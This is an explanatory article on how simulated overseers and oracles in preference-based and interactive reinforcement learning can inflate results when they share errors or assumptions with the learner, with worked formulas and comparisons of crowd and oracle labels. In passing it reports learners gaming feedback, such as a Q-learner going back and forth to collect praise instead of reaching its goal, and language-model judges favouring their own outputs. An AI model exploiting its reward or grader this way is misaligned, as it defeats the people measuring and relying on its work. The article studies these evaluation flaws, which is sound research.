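# Circular results from simulated human feedback: when the overseer resembles the learner

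## How simulated feedback replaces people, and what makes a test circular

Simulated human feedback is feedback that a program gives in place of a person while researchers train or test a machine-learning system, such as a robot controller, a chatbot or a film recommender. The system is the *learner*, and the program is a *simulated overseer*. The overseer might look up the right answer, follow a formula for how people respond, or be a second trained model. A simulated overseer that computes its feedback from the known correct reward or label is an *oracle*.

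Researchers run such tests to find out whether a method would work with people. A test can mislead because the overseer is a poor copy of a person, or because it makes the same mistakes as the learner. In the second case, the overseer gives the learner good marks for its mistakes, and nobody notices until real people look at the results. *Shared error* is error that the learner and the simulated overseer have in common but people do not have. *Circularity* is the inflation of a measured result by shared error.

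### The feedback loop and the price of people

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. For many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward from people instead, with three processes running at the same time:

1. A policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, acts in an environment and produces recordings of behaviour.
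2. The program picks pairs of clips from those recordings, each one to two seconds long, and a person marks the better clip.
3. A second network, the *reward model*, fits the comparisons collected so far, and its scores become the reward that the policy trains on.

The updated policy behaves differently, which yields new clips to compare, and so the loop continues.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more general loop with one extra step, which translates a person's feedback into something a reward model can learn from. The feedback might be a button press, a slider movement or a typed sentence. Translating it requires an assumption about how people get from what they want to the feedback they give. This assumption is called the *response model*, and much of the trouble with simulated feedback starts with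 it.

A program can replace the person without changing the rest of the loop. Christiano and colleagues did this themselves for comparison, using an oracle that immediately answered each query by choosing the clip that had earned more reward in the underlying task.

Simulated feedback is attractive because it saves human time. The human contractors took three to five seconds over an average query, and an experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. That is manageable for one run, but a researcher who wants to compare ten variants of a method, with five random seeds each, needs fifty runs.

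For language models, simulated feedback saves money as well as time. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator for chatbot training in which language models compare the outputs. It cost $6 per 1,000 outputs, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) put the price of a human preference example at about $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones for a helpfulness task, a ratio of about 130 to one. The ratio is rough because the human price is an estimate from labour costs that another team published in 2022, but no reasonable correction would bring the two prices close to equal.

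Another reason, according to Dubois and colleagues, is that other researchers cannot replicate a human evaluation exactly, because new raters give new ratings. A program can give the same ratings again as long as it hasn't changed. Banerjee and colleagues used only models whose weights they could download, partly so that no company could update a judge halfway through the study.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

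The usual response model for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a score r, and the probability that a person prefers option A to option B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))]

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training a reward model applies the formula in reverse, adjusting the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

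Christiano and colleagues scored each clip by adding up the predicted rewards at each moment in it. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, so the predicted probability that the person picks either clip never rises above 95%.

Each of these choices is an assumption about people. Summing the moments in a clip, for instance, assumes that a viewer doesn't care when the good part comes. A viewer who judges mostly by the ending would violate that assumption, but an oracle that adds up the task's reward over the clip always satisfies it.

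### Three links between overseer and learner

Training data usually fits more than one rule. Suppose every apple in a set of photographs is red and every pear is green. The rules "red things are apples" and "round things are apples" fit the photographs equally well. A learner prefers one rule over the other because of its *inductive bias*, which comes from its architecture, features, built-in assumptions and earlier training. A learner biased toward colour will call a green apple a pear. A simulated overseer with the same bias will mark that answer correct, while a person would mark it wrong.

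The resemblance can enter by three routes, and a single experiment may contain all of them.

A shared response model can make a test circular: the overseer produces feedback by the same rule that the learner uses to interpret it. Christiano and colleagues describe a 2012 example by Wilson and others, who inferred the reward with a Bayesian model and drew their "synthetic" human feedback from that same model. The feedback was therefore guaranteed to fit the learner's assumptions about how people answer. The oracle used by Christiano and colleagues is a partial case, because it sums reward over the clip, as their reward model does, but never answers at random.

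**Shared features, architecture or training data.** The two programs make the same mistakes because they were built or trained in similar ways, as in the apple example, even though nobody wrote the same rule into both. Large language models learn from overlapping text, and Lambert notes research in which language models used as judges preferred their own responses to those of other models.

The study by Banerjee and colleagues shows how hard it is to avoid circularity. One language model, Qwen-3-32B, labelled the synthetic training data, and a different one, gpt-oss-20b, judged how often the finished models beat a reference answer. Using two models removes the most obvious overlap. But the grader was still a language model, and the models trained on synthetic data had learned from a language model's preferences, while those trained on human data had learned from people's. Synthetic data matched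 or beat human data at every budget where the study trained on both, and some of that lead could come from similar preferences in the labeller and grader.

The researchers checked the grader against two of themselves, on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. The grader therefore tracks human opinion about as well as a person does, but the sample is so small that chance alone could move each figure by ten points, so this check would not reveal a moderate bias toward the synthetic side.

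Some experiments use the overseer's standard as the final score. In their oracle runs, Christiano and colleagues used the task's reward both to answer the queries and to grade the policy. AlpacaFarm used a pool of 13 simulated annotators to label the training comparisons, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random to imitate human inconsistency. It then used the same pool, without the flips, to compute the final win rates.

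Whether a shared standard does harm depends on what it measures. If the aim is a high score in an Atari game, grading by the score is correct. If the reward only approximates what people want, the learner and the grader share the same approximation error. Metz and colleagues remark that a true reward may not exist for matters of taste, in which case the experimenter has chosen whatever number the experiment treats as the truth. A shared standard doesn't necessarily make a result wrong. When Dubois and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline with human labels and human grading, the methods ranked in nearly the same order as before.

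### The inverse crime

Applied mathematicians ran into this problem decades earlier. Solving an inverse problem means working out a hidden object from indirect measurements. Electrical impedance tomography, for example, estimates the conductivity inside a body from voltages at electrodes on the skin. The solver uses a *forward model*, a program that predicts the voltages from a given conductivity, and adjusts the estimated conductivity until the predictions match the measurements.

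To test a solver without a patient, a researcher invents a body, computes its voltages, and checks whether the solver can recover what was inside. If the solver uses the same forward model that computed the voltages, the model's errors cancel out, because the solver only has to undo the calculation that made the data. In a 1992 textbook on scattering theory, Colton and Kress called this an "inverse crime" and told readers to generate test data with a program that has "no connection" to the solver.

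In the case of feedback, the hidden object is what the person wants, the forward model is the response model, and the measurements are the comparisons. The test Wilson and others ran is an inverse crime in the strict sense.

In *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* (2004), Lionheart describes running the solver on data from its own forward model as a sensible first check, because a failure there points to a bug. After that, the data should come from an independent model, or at least from a much finer mesh (the grid of cells on which the computer solves the equations) that isn't just a subdivision of the solver's own. He also warns against "tweaking", or adjusting a program's settings until the picture matches the known answer, and recommends blind trials to prevent it.

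Researchers still follow the mesh rule. *A variational framework for Bayesian inversion in moving boundary Darcy flow* (2026), a study of fluid moving through porous material, computed its one-dimensional test data on 1,000 cells and ran the inversion on 250. But it drew the "true" material from the same prior distribution that the inversion assumes, so the finer mesh removed only one source of circularity.

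*The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) argues that using the same model to generate and invert data is not always a mistake. It works through small cases with one unknown and one measurement. In one of them, a wave bounces off a flat mirror, and the solver must find the mirror's position from the reflection. Even with identical models, the solver finds infinitely many positions, spaced π/k apart, where k sets the frequency of the wave. The same-model test therefore shows that one measurement cannot fix the position. It also suggests measuring at a second frequency and keeping the position that both sets of answers have in common.

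Wirgin also objects that a mismatch between the two models produces errors. If the data follow a quadratic rule, a₁x + a₂x², but the solver assumes a straight line, a₁x, the solver returns x + (a₂/a₁)x² instead of x. With a₂/a₁ = 0.5 and a true value of 0.4, it returns 0.48, which is 20% too high. He argues that anyone who wants accurate answers should want the two models to be close.

Wirgin is right about that, but it doesn't make success on a same-model test good evidence of success with real people. A solver does well on real data when its model is close to nature, and a learner does well with real people when its response model is close to how they respond. A same-model test doesn't check whether either model is that close. Wirgin adds that there is no danger of committing the inverse crime with real data, since nobody knows the model that produced them. His mirror example does show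 that a same-model test can be informative when it fails. A learner that can't recover a goal from an overseer built on its own assumptions has a bug, or is asking questions whose answers don't determine the goal.

How much the inverse crime improves a method's test results varies widely. In *AdjointFlow*, Hanold, Boffi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reconstruct objects from scattered waves, then tested it on data from a cruder numerical solver than the one used to generate its training data. The error nearly doubled on one standard test image set, from 0.379% to 0.726%, but rose only from 1.108% to 1.112% on another and didn't change in a seismic task. The original scores alone would not have revealed these differences.

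A method's ranking can hold up better than its score when the test data change. In *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks*, Zhao, Gallo and colleagues (2015) asked whether they had committed the inverse crime, since the same process had generated their training and test images. They changed the amount of blur in the test data and measured image quality again with a standard index. The score of the network trained on their own mixed loss fell from 0.9829 to 0.9752 but was still the highest. They report that the relationship between the losses held, but the two runners-up, trained on absolute error and on squared error, changed places.

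The same study shows that using the overseer's standard as the final score doesn't always favor the method trained on that standard. When the researchers graded by squared error, the network trained on absolute error beat the one trained on squared error, which had got stuck in a poor solution. Training on the final score makes it possible for a method to exploit that score's faults, but some methods don't.

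### How much shared error adds to a result

A short calculation separates circularity from plain inaccuracy. Let Q be the real quality of an output. The learner can't see Q; it picks outputs by its own estimate R, which is Q plus an error. The simulated overseer and the people who might have done its job also see quality with some error:

R = Q + e_R (the learner's estimate)

J = Q + e_J (the simulated overseer's score)

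H = Q + e_H (the score people would give)

We assume that all of these are jointly normal and that the errors are independent of Q. The learner produces several outputs and keeps the one with the highest R. The selection intensity, i, is the expected number of standard deviations by which the chosen output's R exceeds the average. For the best of 16 outputs, i is about 1.77.

Choosing this way raises R by i × sd(R). For jointly normal quantities, each unit of increase in R brings an expected increase of Cov(X, R)/Var(R) in any other quantity X. Selection therefore raises X by i × Cov(X, R)/sd(R). Since the errors are independent of Q, the two gains are

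gain in J = i [Var(Q) + Cov(e_R, e_J)] / sd(R)

gain in H = i [Var(Q) + Cov(e_R, e_H)] / sd(R)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the amount by which the simulated result overstates what people would report:

overstatement = i [Cov(e_R, e_J) − Cov(e_R, e_H)] / sd(R)

In that line, only the part of the overseer's error that varies with the learner's error counts, minus any part that people share. The overall size of the overseer's error, Var(e_J), does not appear.

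Suppose the variances of Q and of all three errors are 1, and people's errors are independent of both the learner's and the overseer's. Then sd(R) is √2, and choosing the best of 16 raises both real quality and the quality people would report by 1.77/1.41, or about 1.25.

| Correlation of overseer's error with learner's | Gain the overseer's scores show | Gain people would report | False gain | Overseer and person agree on random pairs |
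| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 67% |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 67% |

As the last column shows, J and H have a correlation of one half in all three rows before any selection. For normal variables, this means that they pick the same winner in two out of three random pairs, or about 67%. An overseer that doubles the apparent gain therefore does as well on the usual agreement test as one that adds nothing. In AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators on 65% of pairs, and the humans agreed with each other on 66%. These figures are close to 67% only by accident, because of the variances chosen here. But an agreement rate measured on ordinary outputs can't be used to tell whether the overseer shares the learner's errors.

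If an overseer's errors are independent of the learner's, making them three times as large leaves the expected gain at 1.25. The scores vary more, but using nine times as many test cases offsets this. When the overseer resembles the learner, extra test cases only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. A more accurate overseer still helps, because the covariance depends on the size of the errors as well as their correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, halving the overseer's errors cuts the false gain from 0.62 to 0.31.

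Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. Low noise therefore does little to make up for the bias if the learner has the same one.

Harder selection increases the absolute size of the false gain. For one method, Dubois and colleagues selected the best of 1,024 by default, which puts i at about 3.25. At a correlation of 0.5, the false gain then grows from 0.62 to about 1.15, though it is still half of the true gain.

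When people share the overseer's bias, simulated feedback can still predict their ratings accurately. Suppose raters and the overseer both like long answers more than they should, and the learner has started to pad its answers. If the errors of both correlate at 0.5 with the learner's, both sets of ratings show a gain of 1.87, so the simulation doesn't overstate the human result. Both overstate the real gain in quality, which is only 1.25. If people had the bias and the overseer lacked it, the simulation would understate the human result.

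The formula describes one round of picking from a fixed pool. Training changes the pool, often drastically, and real errors need not be normally distributed or independent of quality, so the figures are a guide only to direction and rough size. A comparison between two methods still favors the better one if both share the same amount of error with the overseer, because the false gain cancels. If one method shares more error with the overseer, the comparison is biased toward that method, and correcting for this requires some human labels on the outputs of both.

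## Labels computed from the true reward, compared with a crowd of people

Most research on learning control tasks from preferences gets its labels from an oracle that adds up the known reward in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. The oracle can use quantities that a person watching a video can't observe directly. For instance, the standard versions of the simulated robot tasks in the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues penalize large torques (twisting forces at the joints).

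### The oracle and its imperfect variants

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered perfect answers unrealistic and built a benchmark with several imperfect versions of the oracle. Each version changes one thing:

| Variant | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their totals differ by less than a threshold |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip's total reaches a threshold |
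| Myopic | Multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each step before the end of the clip, so a moment ten steps from the end counts about a third as much as the last one |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Stochastic | Picks a clip at random, with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the two totals |

All five variants still compute their answers from the same reward, so none can represent a person who wants something the reward leaves out, such as a graceful gait. Flipping one label in ten at random adds noise, but this noise is independent of the learner and doesn't inflate a result. The stochastic variant is close to an inverse crime, because the reward model fits the same formula that produced the labels.

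Lee and colleagues also use the true reward to grade the trained policy. They divide the total reward it collects by the total collected by a policy trained directly on the true reward.

The choice of simulated teacher can change which method wins. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested several learning methods with these teachers. With the plain oracle, MRN, a method designed to need fewer labels, beat the older PEBBLE on three of four tasks and tied on the fourth. On a hammering task, MRN succeeded 67% of the time and PEBBLE 37%. When labels were randomly flipped, PEBBLE beat MRN on all six tasks, averaged over five error rates of up to 30%, and the success rates on hammering were 26% for PEBBLE and 6% for MRN. Results varied widely between runs, so the hammering figures are weak evidence by themselves, but PEBBLE's lead on all six tasks is stronger evidence.

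### Fifty people for every pair of clips

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared the plain oracle with a large crowd by training a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. For each task they trained one policy on the oracle's labels, one on the crowd's labels and one directly on the task's reward, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

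Training lasted 500,000 steps. Feedback came in ten rounds, the first at step 10,000 and the last at step 190,000. Each round supplied 100 labelled pairs, so each policy that learned from labels used 1,000 of them.

Fifty people judged each pair after reading a short description of the task. They could choose either clip, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't tell. The researchers used the majority answer as the label and discarded pairs for which the majority couldn't tell. A total of 2,033 people gave about 280,000 judgements. Most studies have one person label each pair, so these labels are probably close to the best that people can give.

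The scores below are normalized returns. A score of 1 means the policy earned as much of the task's reward as a policy trained directly on that reward.

| Task | Crowd, up to step 190,000 | Oracle, up to step 190,000 | Crowd, after step 190,000 | Oracle, after step 190,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

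The two sources of labels did equally well until the last round of feedback. After that, the oracle was ahead on every task, by a wide margin on the stand task and a small one on the run task.

The crowd and the oracle labeled the same clips only in the first round, because after that each policy generated its own. The first-round policies had only moved at random and explored, without any information about the task, so the researchers could use the same 200 pairs for all three tasks. They dropped 27 pairs that people couldn't judge, had the oracle label the rest, and trained policies on each set of labels for 20,000 steps.

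| Task | Crowd's return | Oracle's return | Pairs with the same label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 71% |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 75% |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 58% |

The learner trained on the crowd's labels earned more of the true reward than the one trained on the oracle's labels, which were computed from that reward. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties explain the difference. People often called two clips equal, while the oracle never did in this round.

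The training formula shows why this could help. Let d be the reward model's score for the first clip minus its score for the second. If the label favors the first clip, the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), which keeps falling as d grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. If the label is a tie, the loss is lowest at d = 0. Early in training, both clips may show the walker thrashing on the floor, with one earning slightly more reward by luck. The oracle's label then trains the reward model to find a difference that hardly matters, while a tie trains it to score the clips alike. *B-Pref* reports a similar result on a difficult task with a four-legged robot, where the equal and skip variants produced better policies than the plain oracle.

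Ties also make the crowd and the oracle seem to disagree more than they do. The oracle's labels never included ties, so every tie from the crowd counted as a disagreement. The 58% agreement for run leaves 42% of pairs, which can include ties as well as pairs where people chose the opposite clip.

Filtering the crowd's labels by agreement didn't reliably improve them. When the researchers kept only the 100 pairs on which people agreed most, the return on the walk task was 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 pairs chosen at random. The return on stand was also lower, while the return on run rose slightly, from 1.01 to 1.08.

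### Why the crowd fell behind late in training

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people guide a policy less well once its behavior gets close to the goal. That may be true, but a gap could appear in their scores late in training even if people guided the policy perfectly.

Suppose people judge walking by a standard h, while the task's reward is r. By definition, the best policy according to h can't earn more r than the best policy according to r, and it will usually earn less unless the two standards coincide. This hardly matters early on, because a walker that stops falling over has improved by both standards. Later, h and r may disagree about the remaining improvements. If we score policies only by r, we count every such disagreement as a human failure.

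The crowd's answers don't fit well with the view that people could no longer tell good clips from bad ones. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means chance and 1 means unanimity, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. On stand, which had the widest late gap, ties became steadily rarer and most pairs ended with high agreement. This suggests the fifty people shared a clear opinion rather than guessing. Walk and run fit the paper's explanation better, because ties became more common again partway through training. Agreement also doesn't prove that people were right, because they could all miss the same flaw in a short clip.

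Another possible explanation for the gap is how well the two reward models scored behavior that nobody had labelled. Feedback stopped at step 190,000, and each policy spent the remaining 62% of training against a reward model that no longer changed. The oracle has an advantage here because of circularity. It sums reward over a clip as the reward model does, so some setting of the reward model can reproduce its labels exactly, which is not guaranteed for the crowd's labels.

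The crowd-trained "walk" policies earned 80% of the reference return late in training, but in the published frames both of the walker's feet leave the ground, so it is actually running. According to the paper, the walk and run behaviors may have been swapped. If the pictured policy is typical, neither the crowd's labels nor the task's reward did much to rule out running. The same score could therefore describe a failure to a viewer who insisted on walking and a success to one who only wanted smooth forward movement.

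Showing the finished policies to new people, without saying which labels had trained them, would help settle the question. If viewers preferred the oracle-trained policies, the crowd's labels did produce worse behavior, and if they preferred the crowd-trained ones, the late gap came from the scoring. The study reports no such comparison, although collecting a few hundred more judgements would have been little extra work beyond the 280,000 it collected.

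### Earlier comparisons on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues had already run their method with both human labels and oracle labels, which are computed from the true reward. On simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as useful as oracle labels to equally useful, depending on the task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, however, human labels did much better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright". On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse.

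Two games were exceptions. In Qbert, the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the resulting policy beat one the researchers trained on the game's score with a standard algorithm.

Rewarding steps towards a goal, as people did in Enduro, is called reward shaping, and it can also do harm. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined preferences with demonstrations of play. Human labels beat labels computed from the true reward only in Beamrider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The researchers blame people's attempts at shaping, which taught the reward model the wrong goal. In Pong the goal is to score well, so the lower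 score there means that the human labels did lead to worse play.

This evidence is thin. Each human result in the 2017 study comes from a single run, while the oracle results average three or five runs. Christiano and colleagues also used only oracle labels when they removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered, so those experiments can't show whether the versions would rank in the same order with human labels.

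### Whether methods keep their ranking

Oracle labels can be useful for research even if every score they produce is wrong, as long as they rank methods correctly. Metcalf and colleagues varied the labels but not the learning method, so they can't say whether the ranking is correct. Their conclusion that oracle labels are suitable for developing and comparing methods therefore goes beyond what they tested.

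*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared three reward models on both kinds of label. The simplest scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. The second has a memory, so earlier moments can affect later scores. The paper's own model, the Preference Transformer, also lets some moments count more than others. With human labels, the average scores on locomotion tasks were 62, 71 and 84, in that order. They were 20, 24 and 49 on maze tasks, and 73, 69 and 75 on robot-arm tasks.

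The oracle works exactly as the simplest model assumes people do. With oracle labels, both rival models did better on some easy tasks, including locomotion, while the Preference Transformer did well with either kind of label. Kim and colleagues report no change in which model won, but the oracle labels hid part of the Preference Transformer's advantage. In this case circularity favored the older models, so a team that tested only with the oracle might have decided that the new model wasn't worth the effort.

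People and the oracle disagreed often on every task. In one maze example, the person took the robot's direction into account and the oracle didn't.

Unlike Metcalf's team, the Preference Transformer team had people compare the finished policies without knowing which was which, and the Preference Transformer's policies won. However, these people were the paper's own authors, who had also labelled the training data. The maze results also need some caution, because another team later avoided the maze tasks over what it called a crucial bug in the environment.

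An, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced DPPO in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. DPPO trains a policy from preferences without first fitting a reward model. They compared it with the Preference Transformer combined with one of two reinforcement-learning algorithms, IQL or CQL. With human labels, DPPO averaged 79 on locomotion tasks, compared with 68 for the IQL version and 62 for the CQL version.

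With oracle labels, DPPO remained first on average and the IQL version scored about the same as before, but the CQL version's score dropped sharply. The CQL version had already been last, so the ranking didn't change, but it fell further behind the IQL version. With human labels, it had beaten the IQL version on two of the six locomotion tasks, so oracle labels alone would have made it look much worse than it was. The paper doesn't explain why perfectly consistent labels lowered its score.

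Some of these differences may be smaller than the variation between experiments. An and colleagues reused the human labels that Kim and colleagues had published for a hopping robot and a walking robot. With the same combination of Preference Transformer and IQL, the score on one hopping task fell from 85 in the original paper to 60 in the rerun, and the score on one walking task fell from 71 to 43. Scores on two other tasks were almost the same. A ten-point difference between human and oracle labels is therefore hard to interpret.

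In *RIME*, too, the same method won with simulated labels and with human ones. Cheng and colleagues designed their method to cope with wrong labels, and it beat PEBBLE on five of six tasks when they flipped the oracle's labels at random. They then asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. The students' answers differed from a hand-written backflip reward in nearly 40% of pairs. Their method still beat PEBBLE, and the published frames show the robot doing consecutive backflips after only 100 labels.

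The paper calls this 40% an error rate, but the students probably differed from the reward mainly on close pairs, or had a different but workable idea of a good backflip. Randomly flipped labels imitate neither kind of disagreement. Random mistakes at that rate would probably have left too little information to teach a backflip, even to a robot that had already explored on its own. A reliable answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit. If each answer had an independent 40% chance of being wrong, it would carry at most 0.03 bits, and all 100 together would carry about three, enough to pick one option out of eight.

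### A result that disappeared with crowd labels

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) released a large public set of crowd labels for control tasks, so other researchers can test their methods on human answers without recruiting people. They warn that results can vary considerably when human labels replace computed ones, depending on the experimental setup and the number of annotators.

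Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used these labels to test a method for active learning, in which the program chooses the questions likely to be most informative. Their main experiments used synthetic labels and allowed 60 questions per task. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to generate the labels, to fit the reward models, and to score each model by the probability it assigned to unseen labels. They also set the method's noise allowance to suit the share of wrong labels they had generated. This is an inverse crime in the strict sense, although it is also the normal way to test such methods.

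On the synthetic labels, choosing which questions to ask clearly beat asking random ones for three of the five methods compared. For the paper's own method, the benefit was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.077). That method did clearly better than three of the other four and about as well as the fourth.

None of the five methods predicted people's answers well on the crowd labels. Actively choosing the questions, which was the reason for using these methods, no longer improved any of them. Zhou and Biyik don't report how the five methods ranked on these labels, so their lead over the rivals remains untested there.

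Scoring by the task's reward can't explain this failure, because the unseen labels came from people too. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd contained people with different preferences, which a method built for a single annotator can't represent. Disagreement between people would also limit how well any model could predict their answers. But the crowd may have followed a different response model, such as judging how far each clip fell short of the best possible behavior. Labels from one person would help separate these explanations. If active learning still failed to beat random questions, disagreement between annotators couldn't be the whole reason.

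## Simulated trainers that follow the learner's own theory of feedback

Instead of comparing clips, people can teach a machine by watching it act and pressing a button for praise or criticism, or by telling it what to do next. These signals need a response model just as comparisons do. Suppose a person presses "good" as a robot turns left. The press could be a reward that the robot should try to earn again, a judgment that left was the right choice, or a comment that the robot did better than usual. Every interactive learning method assumes some such interpretation. A researcher who programs a simulated trainer has to choose one too, and if the two choices match, the test is an inverse crime.

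### Four readings of the same button press

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) sorts interactive methods by the part of the learner that feedback changes: its reward, policy, exploration, or estimates of future reward. The update rules of four well-known methods differ in which part they change and in what the feedback is assumed to mean. In the rules below, s is the situation, a is the action, f is the numerical feedback, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

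Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, treats feedback as reward to add up over time. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from each action and changes it by

ΔQ(s, a) = α [f + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next situation, the maximum is taken over the actions available there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, rests on the assumption that the trainer has already thought about the future. The learner predicts the feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding anything up. If it keeps a separate prediction R(s, a) for each situation and action, the rule is

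ΔR(s, a) = α [f − R(s, a)]

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat feedback as a direct label on the policy: this action was right, or it was wrong. Suppose each label is correct with probability C, independently of the others, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If both answers were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

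P(action is right) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.8, one "right" label makes the probability 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. The learner then combines this probability with what it has learned from experience.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, introduced COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. They model feedback as a comment on improvement. The formal version of improvement is the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the learner takes action a and then carries on as it does now, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions it would usually take. COACH changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

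Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Praise therefore makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) stops common actions from gaining an edge merely because the trainer gets to comment on them more often.

Unlike the other methods, COACH allows a trainer's feedback on an action to change as the learner's policy changes. MacGlashan and colleagues give an example with three actions, which we can value at 0, 5 and 10. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +5 and deserves praise. Once the learner nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −5 and deserves criticism. A policy-shaping learner that receives two "right" labels for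 the middle action early on and two "wrong" labels later ends up with Δ = 0 and a probability of 50%, so it has learned nothing about that action, even though the trainer's opinion of it never changed.

### A trainer for each learner

MacGlashan and colleagues tested Q-learning, TAMER and COACH with simulated trainers that followed each reading. The learner starts in one corner of an 8-by-5 grid and has to reach the next corner along the same edge. Six cells on the direct route are off limits, so it has to go around them. The trainers worked as follows:

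- The task trainer gives +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden cell and 0 otherwise.
- The action trainer does the same but adds +1 whenever the learner makes a move that matches the best policy.
- The improvement trainer gives the advantage of each move, computed from the learner's current policy.

The researchers ran each combination 99 times and recorded the median number of steps to the goal, stopping an episode after 1,000 steps.

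| Trainer | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Learns fastest | Can fail to learn | Poor at first setting, reasonable after a change |
| Action | Poor | Slightly ahead of COACH | Good |
| Improvement | Flounders, and 14% of runs still do badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improve | Best |

With every trainer, the learner whose assumption the trainer followed did best. A test with only one trainer could therefore have shown a clear win for any of the three methods. COACH performed best overall, but it needed a change to learn from the task trainer. In the main test, feedback affected only the latest action, which is a handicap when the only praise comes at the goal. When feedback could also affect earlier actions, COACH learned reasonably well, though more slowly than Q-learning. The study's TAMER was also a simplified version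 that adds αf to its prediction instead of moving the prediction toward f.

Q-learning failed with the action trainer because collecting praise forever was worth more than reaching the goal. A good move earns +1 and a step back earns 0, so the learner can keep earning reward by going back and forth. With the researchers' discount of 0.99, this loop is worth about 50, while the nine-step route to the goal is worth about 13.

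Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, got a different result with a similar trainer. On a 10-by-10 grid, averaged over ten runs, Q-learning did well with right-or-wrong labels. They argue that a learner that always makes the right move earns 1 + γ + γ² and so on, the highest possible total. This argument only works if the praise continues indefinitely. If the episode stops at the goal, the learner can get more reward by going in circles. An algorithm's success can therefore depend on whether the simulated trainer keeps praising the learner after the task is done, which a human trainer would hardly think about.

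The same paper also describes a way to avoid assuming a single interpretation of feedback. Shah and colleagues changed COACH so that later feedback counts for less, and proved that the new version converges whether the trainer gives reward, right-or-wrong or advantage feedback. They wanted this because nobody knows in advance which approach a person will take. The proof assumes a consistent trainer, and for reward and advantage feedback it guarantees only that the learner settles on behavior it can't improve by small steps. They also point to behavioral evidence that people rarely give one-step reward, the kind of feedback standard reinforcement learning is built for.

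### What people do with the button

To find out how people give feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats). The feedback had no effect on the dog's behavior, which the researchers had programmed in advance.

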